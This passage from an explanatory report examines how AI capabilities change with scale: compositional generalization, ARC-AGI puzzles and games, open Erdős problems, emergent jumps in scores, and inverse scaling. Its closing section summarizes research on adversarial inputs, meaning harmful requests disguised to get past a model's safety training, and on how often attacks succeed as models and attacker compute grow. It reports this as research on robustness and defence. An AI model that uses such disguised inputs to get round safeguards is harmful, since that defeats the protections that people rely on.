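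Performance does not improve at the same pace across academic subjects. Held and colleagues describe the subjects as converging, and the narrowing is well supported within the measured range. But a ratio of losses that falls as a power of compute does not stop at 1. With the Nemotron-CC figures, another hundredfold increase in compute would reopen the gap in the other direction, making the loss on humanities questions 17 per cent lower than the loss on science and mathematics.

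Both trends would eventually stop if each loss approaches a minimum, as in Brandfonbrener's formula, because the ratio of the losses would settle at the ratio of the two minimums. A gap that widens at 10^20 operations could then level off or start to narrow at a larger scale. Predicting which will happen requires estimates of both minimums, and estimates from small models are poor.

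## New combinations and new problems

A Nigerian newspaper article differs from an American one, but nearly everything in it follows patterns in a model's training data. Inputs can also be new in a stronger sense, with three degrees of novelty. The mildest is a new instance of a known pattern. A model trained on millions of additions may never have been trained on 48,217 + 30,956, but the usual procedure solves it. A new combination of known parts is harder, such as a picture of a melted apple for a model trained only on melted cheese and solid apples. The hardest is a problem whose rule was not in the training data. For example, a puzzle might show three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second.

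The boundaries depend on what counts as a part, since an unfamiliar rule may combine familiar ideas such as symmetry and counting. They also depend on the training data, because a puzzle is not very new to a model that has trained on thousands like it.

A falling average loss is weak evidence of progress on the two harder kinds. Held-out text comes from the same source as the training text, so it consists mostly of new instances of known patterns. New combinations and unfamiliar rules are presumably so rare in it that the average could fall a long way without the model getting any better at them, as with research mathematics. To measure progress on either kind, researchers need tests that contain only that kind.

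### Colours and shapes

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image networks to name two properties of each picture, such as colour and shape. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in k combinations during training. With three colours, three shapes and k = 2, the network trains on six of the nine combinations and is tested on the other three.

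The networks were almost always right about the combinations they had trained on. On new combinations, accuracy fell by 27 to 95 per cent, although every dataset had at least one property on which it fell by only 3 to 17 per cent. The researchers used the test results to pick the best point in each training run, which favoured the networks.

With coloured handwritten digits, accuracy on the digit fell by about 78 per cent, to roughly 22 per cent, which is below the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. A network can do worse than chance if it relies partly on colour to name the digit. If it has seen a red 1 and a red 2 but never a red 3, red counts as evidence against 3, and the test consists of the colour-digit pairs that were missing from training.

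With four times as many pictures of the same combinations, the network still showed drops of 60 to 80 per cent. This is weaker evidence against scale than it sounds, because each value in that experiment appeared in only one combination. If every red shape is a square and every square is red, the labels "red" and "square" always occur together, so no number of these pictures can show which label refers to the colour.

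Accuracy on unseen combinations rose as the training set included a larger share of all combinations, and the network's internal activity also changed.

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | About chance | Does not reliably distinguish the values |
| 25 to 75% | 60 to 80% | Distinguishes the values, but is only partly linear |
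| Over 75% | Over 90% on most datasets | Mostly linear |

In a linear representation, the activity for a red square is the sum of one list of numbers for red and another for square. Suppose the activity is (3, 1) for red squares, (1, 1) for blue squares and (1, 4) for blue circles. Changing blue to red adds (2, 0) whatever the shape, so the activity for a red circle must be (3, 4), even if the network never trained on one.

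Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network's activity is perfectly linear and has enough independent directions for all the values, two combinations per value are enough to learn a classifier that gets all the rest right. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that means 200 combinations out of 10,000. But the proof assumes the network already has this linear structure, and in the experiments networks acquired it only after training on most of the combinations. The proof does not show how a network could acquire the structure from fewer combinations.

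Pretraining on large image collections supplies some of it. The researchers tested CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. With a classifier built on top and trained on two combinations per value, the best model on each dataset exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on at least one property. CLIP was strongest on colour and the newer version of DINO on shape, but neither was reliable on every property. Both kept improving as the classifier was trained on more varied combinations.

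### When larger networks do combine parts

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built artificial tasks from modules, each a set of weights for a small network. For each task, they added together the weights of a few modules to get a network that turns inputs into outputs. An ordinary feed-forward network receives an input and a description of the task, such as "use module A and module B", and has to produce the same output as the task's network.

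The networks did better on combinations left out of training when they were trained on more distinct tasks. Larger networks also did better, provided there were enough training tasks. The number of training tasks needed rose more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks' predictions accounted for 95 to 100 per cent of the variation in the outputs of unseen tasks. Results were similar whether the task was described by a list of modules, an English instruction or a few worked examples, though some descriptions required a larger network.

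Redhardt and colleagues argue that larger networks need not do worse, despite having more room to memorise each training task separately, because combining modules requires less capacity. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 modules from 100 and 2.5 billion ways to choose 5 from 200, so doubling the number of modules gives a network that memorises tasks about 34 times as much to store. They prove that the number of neurons needed to combine modules grows only in proportion to the number of modules, which is a precise version of the compression argument for scaling. They prove only that a compact solution exists, not that training will find it, although training usually did in these experiments.

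Networks failed on new combinations of modules when the training tasks covered the modules poorly. This happened when a module never appeared in training. It also happened when the modules fell into separate groups that never mixed, because different rules for combining them would then fit the training tasks equally well. A few very common modules did not lower performance, but a few rare ones lowered it noticeably. A network can easily memorise the handful of tasks in which a rare module appears, so training does little to make it learn the module in a reusable form.

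The two studies therefore agree that the main condition is training on enough different combinations. For Redhardt's group, more data meant more combinations, while in the experiment where extra data didn't help Uselis's group, it meant more pictures of the same combinations. The requirement that groups of modules mix also applies to the two-combination proof. If red and blue appear only as squares and circles, and green and yellow only as stars and crosses, each value appears in two combinations, but the two groups never mix.

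The studies also link performance to how well the parts of a task can be decoded from a network's internal activity. In Redhardt's experiments, the better a linear decoder could identify the modules in unseen tasks, the better the network performed on them. The same relation held more loosely in four image generators given prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. How well a decoder could recover the parts of the prompt from the generator's activity accounted for 49 to 76 per cent of the variation in the share of correct pictures between kinds of prompt.

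How many combinations a network needs to see in training depends on the number of parts. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, and always trained on a third of the possible commands. It carried out 85.1 per cent of the commands it hadn't trained on when the vocabulary allowed 180 commands, but only 29 per cent when it allowed 48. The larger vocabulary also meant 60 training commands instead of 16, so we can't tell whether the variety or the number of training commands made the difference.

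Ordinary data covers combinations unevenly. Uselis and colleagues note that most pairs of adjectives and nouns never occur together in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images. Adding more web data fills some gaps, but it adds far more examples of common pairs than of rare ones, and Redhardt's networks did badly when parts were rare. Early work on language gave mixed results. *-CFQ* (2020), which tested networks on translating questions into database queries, found that new combinations remained difficult at every size of training set, though more data kept helping. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a study by Qiu and colleagues in which larger language models did no better than smaller ones, or even worse, after further training on such a task. Larger models did do better when given examples in the prompt instead, but smaller models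 with further training still beat them.

### Concepts that were in the data all along

Some apparent successes on new problems involve things like those in the training data. Researchers call a model's performance zero-shot when it does a task without training examples for that task. CLIP can classify photographs of goldfish zero-shot by comparing each one with the words "a photo of a goldfish", but its training data may have contained thousands of captioned photographs of goldfish.

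*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data of 34 models. For CLIP models, a concept had to be in both the picture and its caption to count. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of this count. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept adds ten percentage points, the next ten points take another 9,000 examples.

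The relation could have come from near-copies of the test pictures in the training data, since common concepts have more near-copies. To check, the researchers used a model trained on a collection of 200 million pictures from which the 50 million most similar to the test pictures had been removed. Its accuracy was much lower, but still rose with the logarithm of frequency. The same relation held for models trained entirely on synthetic pictures and captions. These checks do not rule out the possibility that rare concepts are also harder to recognise. For example, people also find it difficult to tell a wormsnake from other small brown snakes.

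The researchers then collected 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts. All 40 models they tested scored lower on these than on ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 categories, by up to 20 percentage points. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

We would expect part of that narrowing on any test with a maximum score. If a model has 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and 60 per cent on the rare concepts, and both accuracies improve equally on the probit scale that Miller's group used, the rare concepts gain about 1.4 points for every point on ImageNet. On that scale, larger models may therefore have improved only slightly faster on rare concepts than on common ones.

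A larger crawl of the web would not change which concepts are rare. Concept frequencies were strongly correlated across the four collections, which held between 3 million and 400 million pictures, even though their makers had selected the pictures in very different ways. More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in all four collections.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Changing a single rule in a task that a model does well can show whether it has learned a general procedure or one tied to the usual case. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks, including two-digit addition in unusual number bases. In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9 the answer is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. The procedure is the same except that carrying starts at nine instead of ten.

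The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4, in per cent, when the prompt told it to work step by step.

| Task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, no examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Two digits, 16 examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Four digits, no examples | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

Misunderstanding the instructions explains only a little of the drop, since GPT-4 could name the next number in base 9 in 90 per cent of cases. Distance from base 10 does not explain it either. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to 10, but GPT-4 did better in 8 and 16, which are much more common in text because programmers use them. If a model had a fully general procedure for addition, its accuracy should not depend on how often people use a base.

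The other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly judged whether chess openings were legal in 87.8 per cent of cases, but in only 53.6 per cent when the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Its accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5 to 24.8 per cent when the language numbered the items in a list from one instead of zero.

Still, the models scored above chance on most altered tasks, and those that did better on the usual version mostly did better on the altered one. Sixteen examples closed most of the gap on the addition task, which would be hard to explain if GPT-4 had only memorised sums in base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that recall and general reasoning coexist. Some of the altered tasks may also be inherently harder, and people might need longer for them too. The models all date from 2023, before developers began training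 models to reason at length, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current systems.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Base 9 is uncommon, but textbooks cover it. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to try to test problems whose rules solvers couldn't have found in a textbook. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and symmetry, and people spend about 30 seconds on each.

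More pretraining improved scores on this test very little. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20 per cent for five years, until 2024, while language models grew enormously. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that even the newest models of March 2026 did poorly when they had to answer without reasoning first.

The first large gains came from letting a system adapt to each puzzle. Test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters on a puzzle's examples before the network answers it, reached 53.5 per cent in a 2024 competition. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which generate long chains of working before answering, also did much better than their predecessors.

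Some of the later systems are tiny. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and refines its answer over many passes, scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and looks for a short description of each puzzle, scored between 20 and 34 per cent. Both systems are specialised and can't do general language tasks such as writing an email. But if a network that small can infer a third of the rules, a lack of parameters did not hold back language models with billions of them on these puzzles.

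A pretrained model might have many of the right parts and still fail at an unfamiliar task, because it has to find and apply a new rule without a chance to try out ideas and discard the wrong ones. That would be enough to explain the scores. The ARC Prize Foundation goes further, arguing that pretrained models can only memorise and interpolate between things they have seen, so they cannot generalise to unfamiliar tasks at all. This seems too strong, because Redhardt's networks handled unseen combinations without any extra reasoning, and GPT-4 got 23.4 per cent of base-9 sums right even without being told to work step by step.

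Progress on the puzzles also came from training models on similar ones, which made the test puzzles less new. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, which take people about five minutes to work out. The winner of that year's competition scored 24 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter model, using test-time training and large numbers of artificial puzzles. Developers can go further by having a model write and solve puzzles, checking the answers automatically, and training on the working that succeeded. After a model has trained on millions of these, a hidden test puzzle may be little more than a new instance of a pattern it has already learned.

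The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. One piece of evidence is a puzzle it gave to Gemini 3 as bare numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC assigns to them. This shows that the model had learned a good deal about ARC from its training data, but not how much that knowledge raised its score.

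### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games, partly to make this kind of preparation harder. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can take a handful of actions, but gets no instructions and must discover both the goal and the rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning and memory among the abilities that the games add to the earlier tests. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

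The designers tested the novelty of their games by asking whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. For example, if each game takes a 400-line program and a single program of 400 lines or fewer can solve both, the games are probably too similar. This test compares the games only with each other. The designers also tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games, but no such test can compare a game with everything in a model's training data.

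People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, while the best AI systems in March 2026 scored below 1 per cent. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one called the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and to condense long histories.

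Developers can also set how much Astra reasons before each move. The table gives its scores at each setting, in per cent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Every score in this table comes from a model with the same parameters, so pretraining cannot explain any of the differences. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, only the scaffolding differs. With the standard harness, the score more than triples from low to maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, effort makes almost no difference, which suggests that the main obstacle on the standard harness was that the model lost track of its earlier reasoning between turns.

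The rise from below 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent is between different models, so it does reflect changes in training, but size is only one possible cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which gives no way to separate their effects. Training on similar games might also have contributed, since some of the games are public and a developer could make more like them.

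Astra's play is nevertheless hard to dismiss as recall. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record object positions, the effects of each control and its planned moves. With the Provider Adapter, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This disproved ARC Prize's expectation that people would remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. The foundation had also written in its April 2026 paper that reasoning models show limited ability outside familiar domains. That now looks too pessimistic for games of this kind, although they have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not regard the result as evidence that Astra matches people in general.

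### Open problems in mathematics

The training data could always have contained something close to the solution of a puzzle or game. An unsolved problem in mathematics rules out at least the simplest form of this, because nobody has published an answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 such problems, posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them in August 2026 from 652 that were still open, looking for the most important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

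Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The difference is too small to rank the models with much confidence, but Astra's successes weren't lucky. In further attempts with larger budgets and other set-ups, it solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It also solved three more problems at least once, for a total of five, at a cost of over $220,000. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed.

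These scores underestimate what the models can do in mathematics because the proofs must be written in Lean. An OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem with an 18-page argument, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a known result that the argument relied on. A model could therefore find the right idea but reach its spending limit before finishing the Lean proof.

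These problems also test a different kind of novelty from ARC's. The rules of mathematics are familiar to the models, which could also consult an offline collection of 476,000 papers, but no one had found a sequence of steps leading to the answer. An unsolved problem may therefore be closer to a very difficult new combination than to a game with unknown rules, and some solutions may use only standard methods. When Epoch published the five solutions, mathematicians had not yet assessed how original they were.

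By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. They show that AI could solve more of these problems than the first results suggested, but they don't count towards any model's score because they were not produced under the same limits. They also make the test easier for future models, whose training data may include the published proofs. Epoch therefore plans to compare such models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

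## Task performance that jumps, worsens or stays the same

Many tests of language models are all-or-nothing. A Lean proof of an Erdős problem, for example, scores nothing unless it passes the computer's check, however close it comes. The loss, however, falls with every small rise in the probability of a correct token. A smooth fall in loss can therefore produce a test score that stays near zero for a long time and then jumps. On some tests, the score gets worse as models grow.

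### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

If a model gives each correct token in a 20-token answer the same probability p, the probability that it gets the whole answer right is p²⁰.

| Probability of each token | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.4 | 67% |

If a model must get 20 tokens right to complete a task, and its chance of getting each one right is independent, raising that chance from 80 to 90 per cent lowers the loss by 0.118 nats per token and adds 11 percentage points to the success rate. Raising it from 90 to 98 per cent lowers the loss by only 0.085 nats but adds 55 points. The effect grows with the length of the task. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* compares long answers to chip manufacturing, where one failed step can ruin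 the product. With 1,000 steps, raising the reliability of each from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent raises the success rate from 36.8 to about 90 per cent.

The jump is more gradual when questions vary in difficulty. If the probability per token is 0.98 on half of the questions and 0.62 on the other half, the average is 0.80, but the model gets 33 per cent of the answers right. It would get 1 per cent right if the probability were 0.80 on every question.

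Accuracy on multiple-choice tests can also jump, even though the answer may be a single letter. A model scores a point when it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.36 while that of the most likely wrong option falls from 0.35 to 0.32, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. When this happens on many questions at about the same model size, accuracy on the whole test jumps.

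### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

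GPT-3 models did not improve with size at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and even the largest did no better than chance. Their developers suspected that the network design or the next-token objective was the cause, but PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance without the changes they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress. On six of their examples, the loss on the right answer was already falling in small models whose scores had not yet risen. But they could not tell from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise. All-or-nothing scoring also seemed to explain the jumps only partly, because several of their examples were classification tasks, which have no long answers to get partly right.

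Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric produces most of the jumps. They gave arithmetic problems to GPT-3 models of four sizes. As model size increased, the share of fully correct answers jumped, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. On a larger set of problems, even the smallest models sometimes got the whole answer right. A small set can miss this, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will score zero on 100 problems about nine times out of ten.

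They then looked at claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92 per cent of these claims used one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. For the LaMDA family of models, the jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. They also created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitable metric.

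This is strong evidence that a score can jump without a corresponding jump inside the model. The jump in score may still matter to users, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. A smoother metric helps researchers forecast such a jump only if they know how that metric relates to the score users care about.

### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Some jumps remain when the metric is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their 12 tests, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On these, performance stayed at chance until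 the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. That value depends on the text and tokeniser they used, so models trained with different ones would have a different threshold.

On the two exam tests, the average probability of the right option, which is a smooth metric, also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but it can improve without the model learning any answers. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option test and gives a probability of 0.7 to one option at random and 0.1 to each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it learns only to be less confident and gives every option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75. This effect may partly explain the smooth Brier curves for LaMDA.

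Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that some jumps depend on the random seed, which fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting values. At each model size, they trained transformers with hundreds of different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one network at each size could therefore see a jump because one run landed in the failing cluster and the next in the successful one.

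The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a smooth metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer. They also found a true minimum size, since single-layer networks never managed the longer additions, but this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so researchers took two small versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, and replaced some of the last parameters with random values. They did this 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When these questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters formed two clusters, one near 0 per cent accuracy and the other at or above 25 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing. The copies near 0 per cent had not learned to reply with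 one of the options. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25 per cent or more.

Part of a jump on MMLU can therefore come from models learning the test's format. The format probably does not explain all of the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. They suspect that the results differ because MMLU is harder, since it requires the model to know the answer, while RACE supplies the passage that contains it.

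In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the change inside the network, in the attention heads, which are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten training runs at each size. In one task, the model must continue a list of numbers that has started to repeat. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. On average, larger models learned the task earlier in training.

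In a typical run, the probability of the right number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. At the same time, some attention heads stopped spreading their attention evenly and began to focus on the preceding token or the number to copy. Transferring the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint to the earlier one gave the earlier model most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the obstacle was finding the right tokens to attend to. But the checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart, so the change may have taken several hundred steps.

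An artificial task supports the same explanation. Each output depended on three of 16 input bits, and the loss on an output dropped when the network identified those three bits. With its attention biased towards the right bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

The metric explains many of the early examples of jumps in performance, but not all of the later ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes jumps caused by the metric from sharp transitions in networks of limited size and from the formation of a new mechanism. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a new mechanism can develop gradually and still produce a sudden change in behaviour. A network may slowly build a general method while it still relies on memorised answers, and its performance on new problems jumps only once the general method dominates.

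### How many tasks scale predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, showed no trend, jumped, or was too noisy to classify.

Results on the same task also sometimes differed between experiments. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean curve in one study and an uneven one in another that offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses. On a third test, the ranking of two training datasets reversed depending on whether loss was measured on web text or on code. We expect such reversals because models trained on different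 text lie on different loss-to-loss curves.

The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of tasks and models, so it is not an estimate of how many abilities are predictable in general. Poor tuning of the smaller models may also have added noise. In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues conclude that better metrics reduce the irregularity but do not remove it.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. At Apple, they ran 130 training experiments with up to 17 billion parameters and measured accuracy on 12 popular tests. With the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed, accuracy Q followed a simple law in compute C:

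−ln Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants for each test. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, accuracy rises from 1 per cent to 10, 32, 56 and 75 per cent over four such increases. The largest gains come in the middle, with no sudden change in the law.

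The researchers fitted the law to smaller runs, then used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses a smoother, task-specific measure to predict accuracy at about 18 times the compute, with an error of about 2 percentage points in one example.

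These results conflict less with the 39 per cent than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because results near chance were too noisy. Their law can therefore predict how fast a model improves once it has begun to do a task, but has not been shown to predict when a model that is still guessing will begin. They also chose well-known tests that average over many questions, and an average can rise smoothly while performance on individual questions goes up and down.

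### When larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models perform worse, produced 11 winning tasks. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes of this decline, which differ in whether the problem lies in the training objective, the data or the test.

The first is a strong prior, where the model follows what it has memorised instead of the instructions in the prompt. If the prompt tells it to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, a larger model may have memorised the quotation better and so be more likely to give the usual ending. This comes mainly from the objective, which rewards predicting the usual ending because it nearly always comes next in text, and partly from the data, which contains few exceptions.

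Unwanted imitation occurs when a larger model is better at reproducing the misconceptions and prejudices in its training text. The cause is the data, because the training objective is working as intended and cleaner text would change the result.

The other two causes lie mainly in the test. A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the intended one. For example, a model asked "Which of these is not a mammal?" can overlook the "not" and look for a mammal. Spurious few-shot examples are worked examples in the prompt that share a misleading pattern. If the examples ask whether each of several bets was wise, and every wise bet happens to win, a model that is good at finding patterns may judge the next bet by its result instead of its odds.

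*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 winning tasks fell as models grew, then recovered in still larger models. The distractor explanation would produce such a curve. A small model answers two-option questions at random and gets half of them right. A larger one responds to everything in the question except the "not" and scores below half, and a still larger one responds to the whole question. When the prompt included one worked example, every task that had shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. Having the models write out their reasoning turned many of the U-shaped curves into steady improvement.

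McKenzie and colleagues also found the opposite reversal, where performance improved with size and then got worse. A trend measured on small models can therefore reverse in either direction. Recovery seems least certain for unwanted imitation, because predicting a text better does not make the text more accurate. Averages can also mislead, as on a counting task in Zhao's experiments, where average accuracy fell over some ranges of size only because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs kept improving.

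Newer studies look for inverse scaling in ordinary tests instead of specially designed ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports inverse scaling on between 3.9 and 11.3 per cent of the problems in each test, or 115 problems in all. On these, small models averaged 66.1 per cent and large ones 41.5 per cent. The gap is partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose these problems for showing inverse scaling. If two equally good models each answer 60 per cent of questions correctly and independently, the first will be right and the second wrong on about 24 per cent of them by chance. Testing many models on each problem reduces this effect but does not remove it.

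*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found 375 cases in which a larger model that handles both images and text did worse than a smaller one on some type of question. Most of these cases involved perception, some science subjects or spatial reasoning over several images. When the models reasoned step by step, the smaller model's median net lead fell from 8 to 0. The smaller model still led by at least 5 in 96 cases, and the result reversed in 101. Larger models recovered 43.5 per cent of the questions they had lost, so answering without step-by-step reasoning caused much of the problem.

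The remaining cases have several possible causes. Many of the pairs include a mixture-of-experts model, so the larger model may use fewer parameters for each token. The models also differ in training data. This comparison shows that the largest available model is sometimes the wrong choice, but not that adding parameters made a model worse.

### Sensitivity to how probable the answer is

Other weaknesses persist while overall performance improves. A weakness that a perfect next-token predictor would not have should shrink with scale, though perhaps slowly, but one that the training objective does not penalise can stay the same at any model size.

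McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Embers of Autoregression* that models do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Although the decoding procedure is the same for every message, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

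We would expect this from a model that decodes imperfectly and fills the gaps with its knowledge of English. Suppose its decoding favours the correct word over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times more likely at that point in a sentence. Overall, the wrong word is then five times more likely. If better decoding raises the first ratio to 10,000 to 1, the correct word becomes 100 times more likely. The bias shrinks as the model gets better at the task, but remains for answers that are unlikely enough.

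In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested the reasoning model o1. It did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the answer was probable. Much stronger models have appeared since, so we can't infer from this result how large the accuracy gap between probable and improbable answers is now. The training method also differed from that of the earlier models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from size.

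### Inputs designed to cause errors

An adversarial input is one designed to make a model fail, such as a harmful request disguised to get past its training. Such inputs hardly ever occur in ordinary text, so they have almost no effect on the average loss. A model can therefore have a very low loss and still behave badly on the worst input an attacker can find.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested language models' resistance to adversarial attacks over about a thousandfold range of model sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Without special defences, larger models were not consistently harder to attack, so this weakness comes closer to staying the same under ordinary scaling. Attackers succeeded more often when they used more compute. Training on adversarial inputs made models more resistant, and larger models were often better at extending what they learned to new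 kinds of attack.

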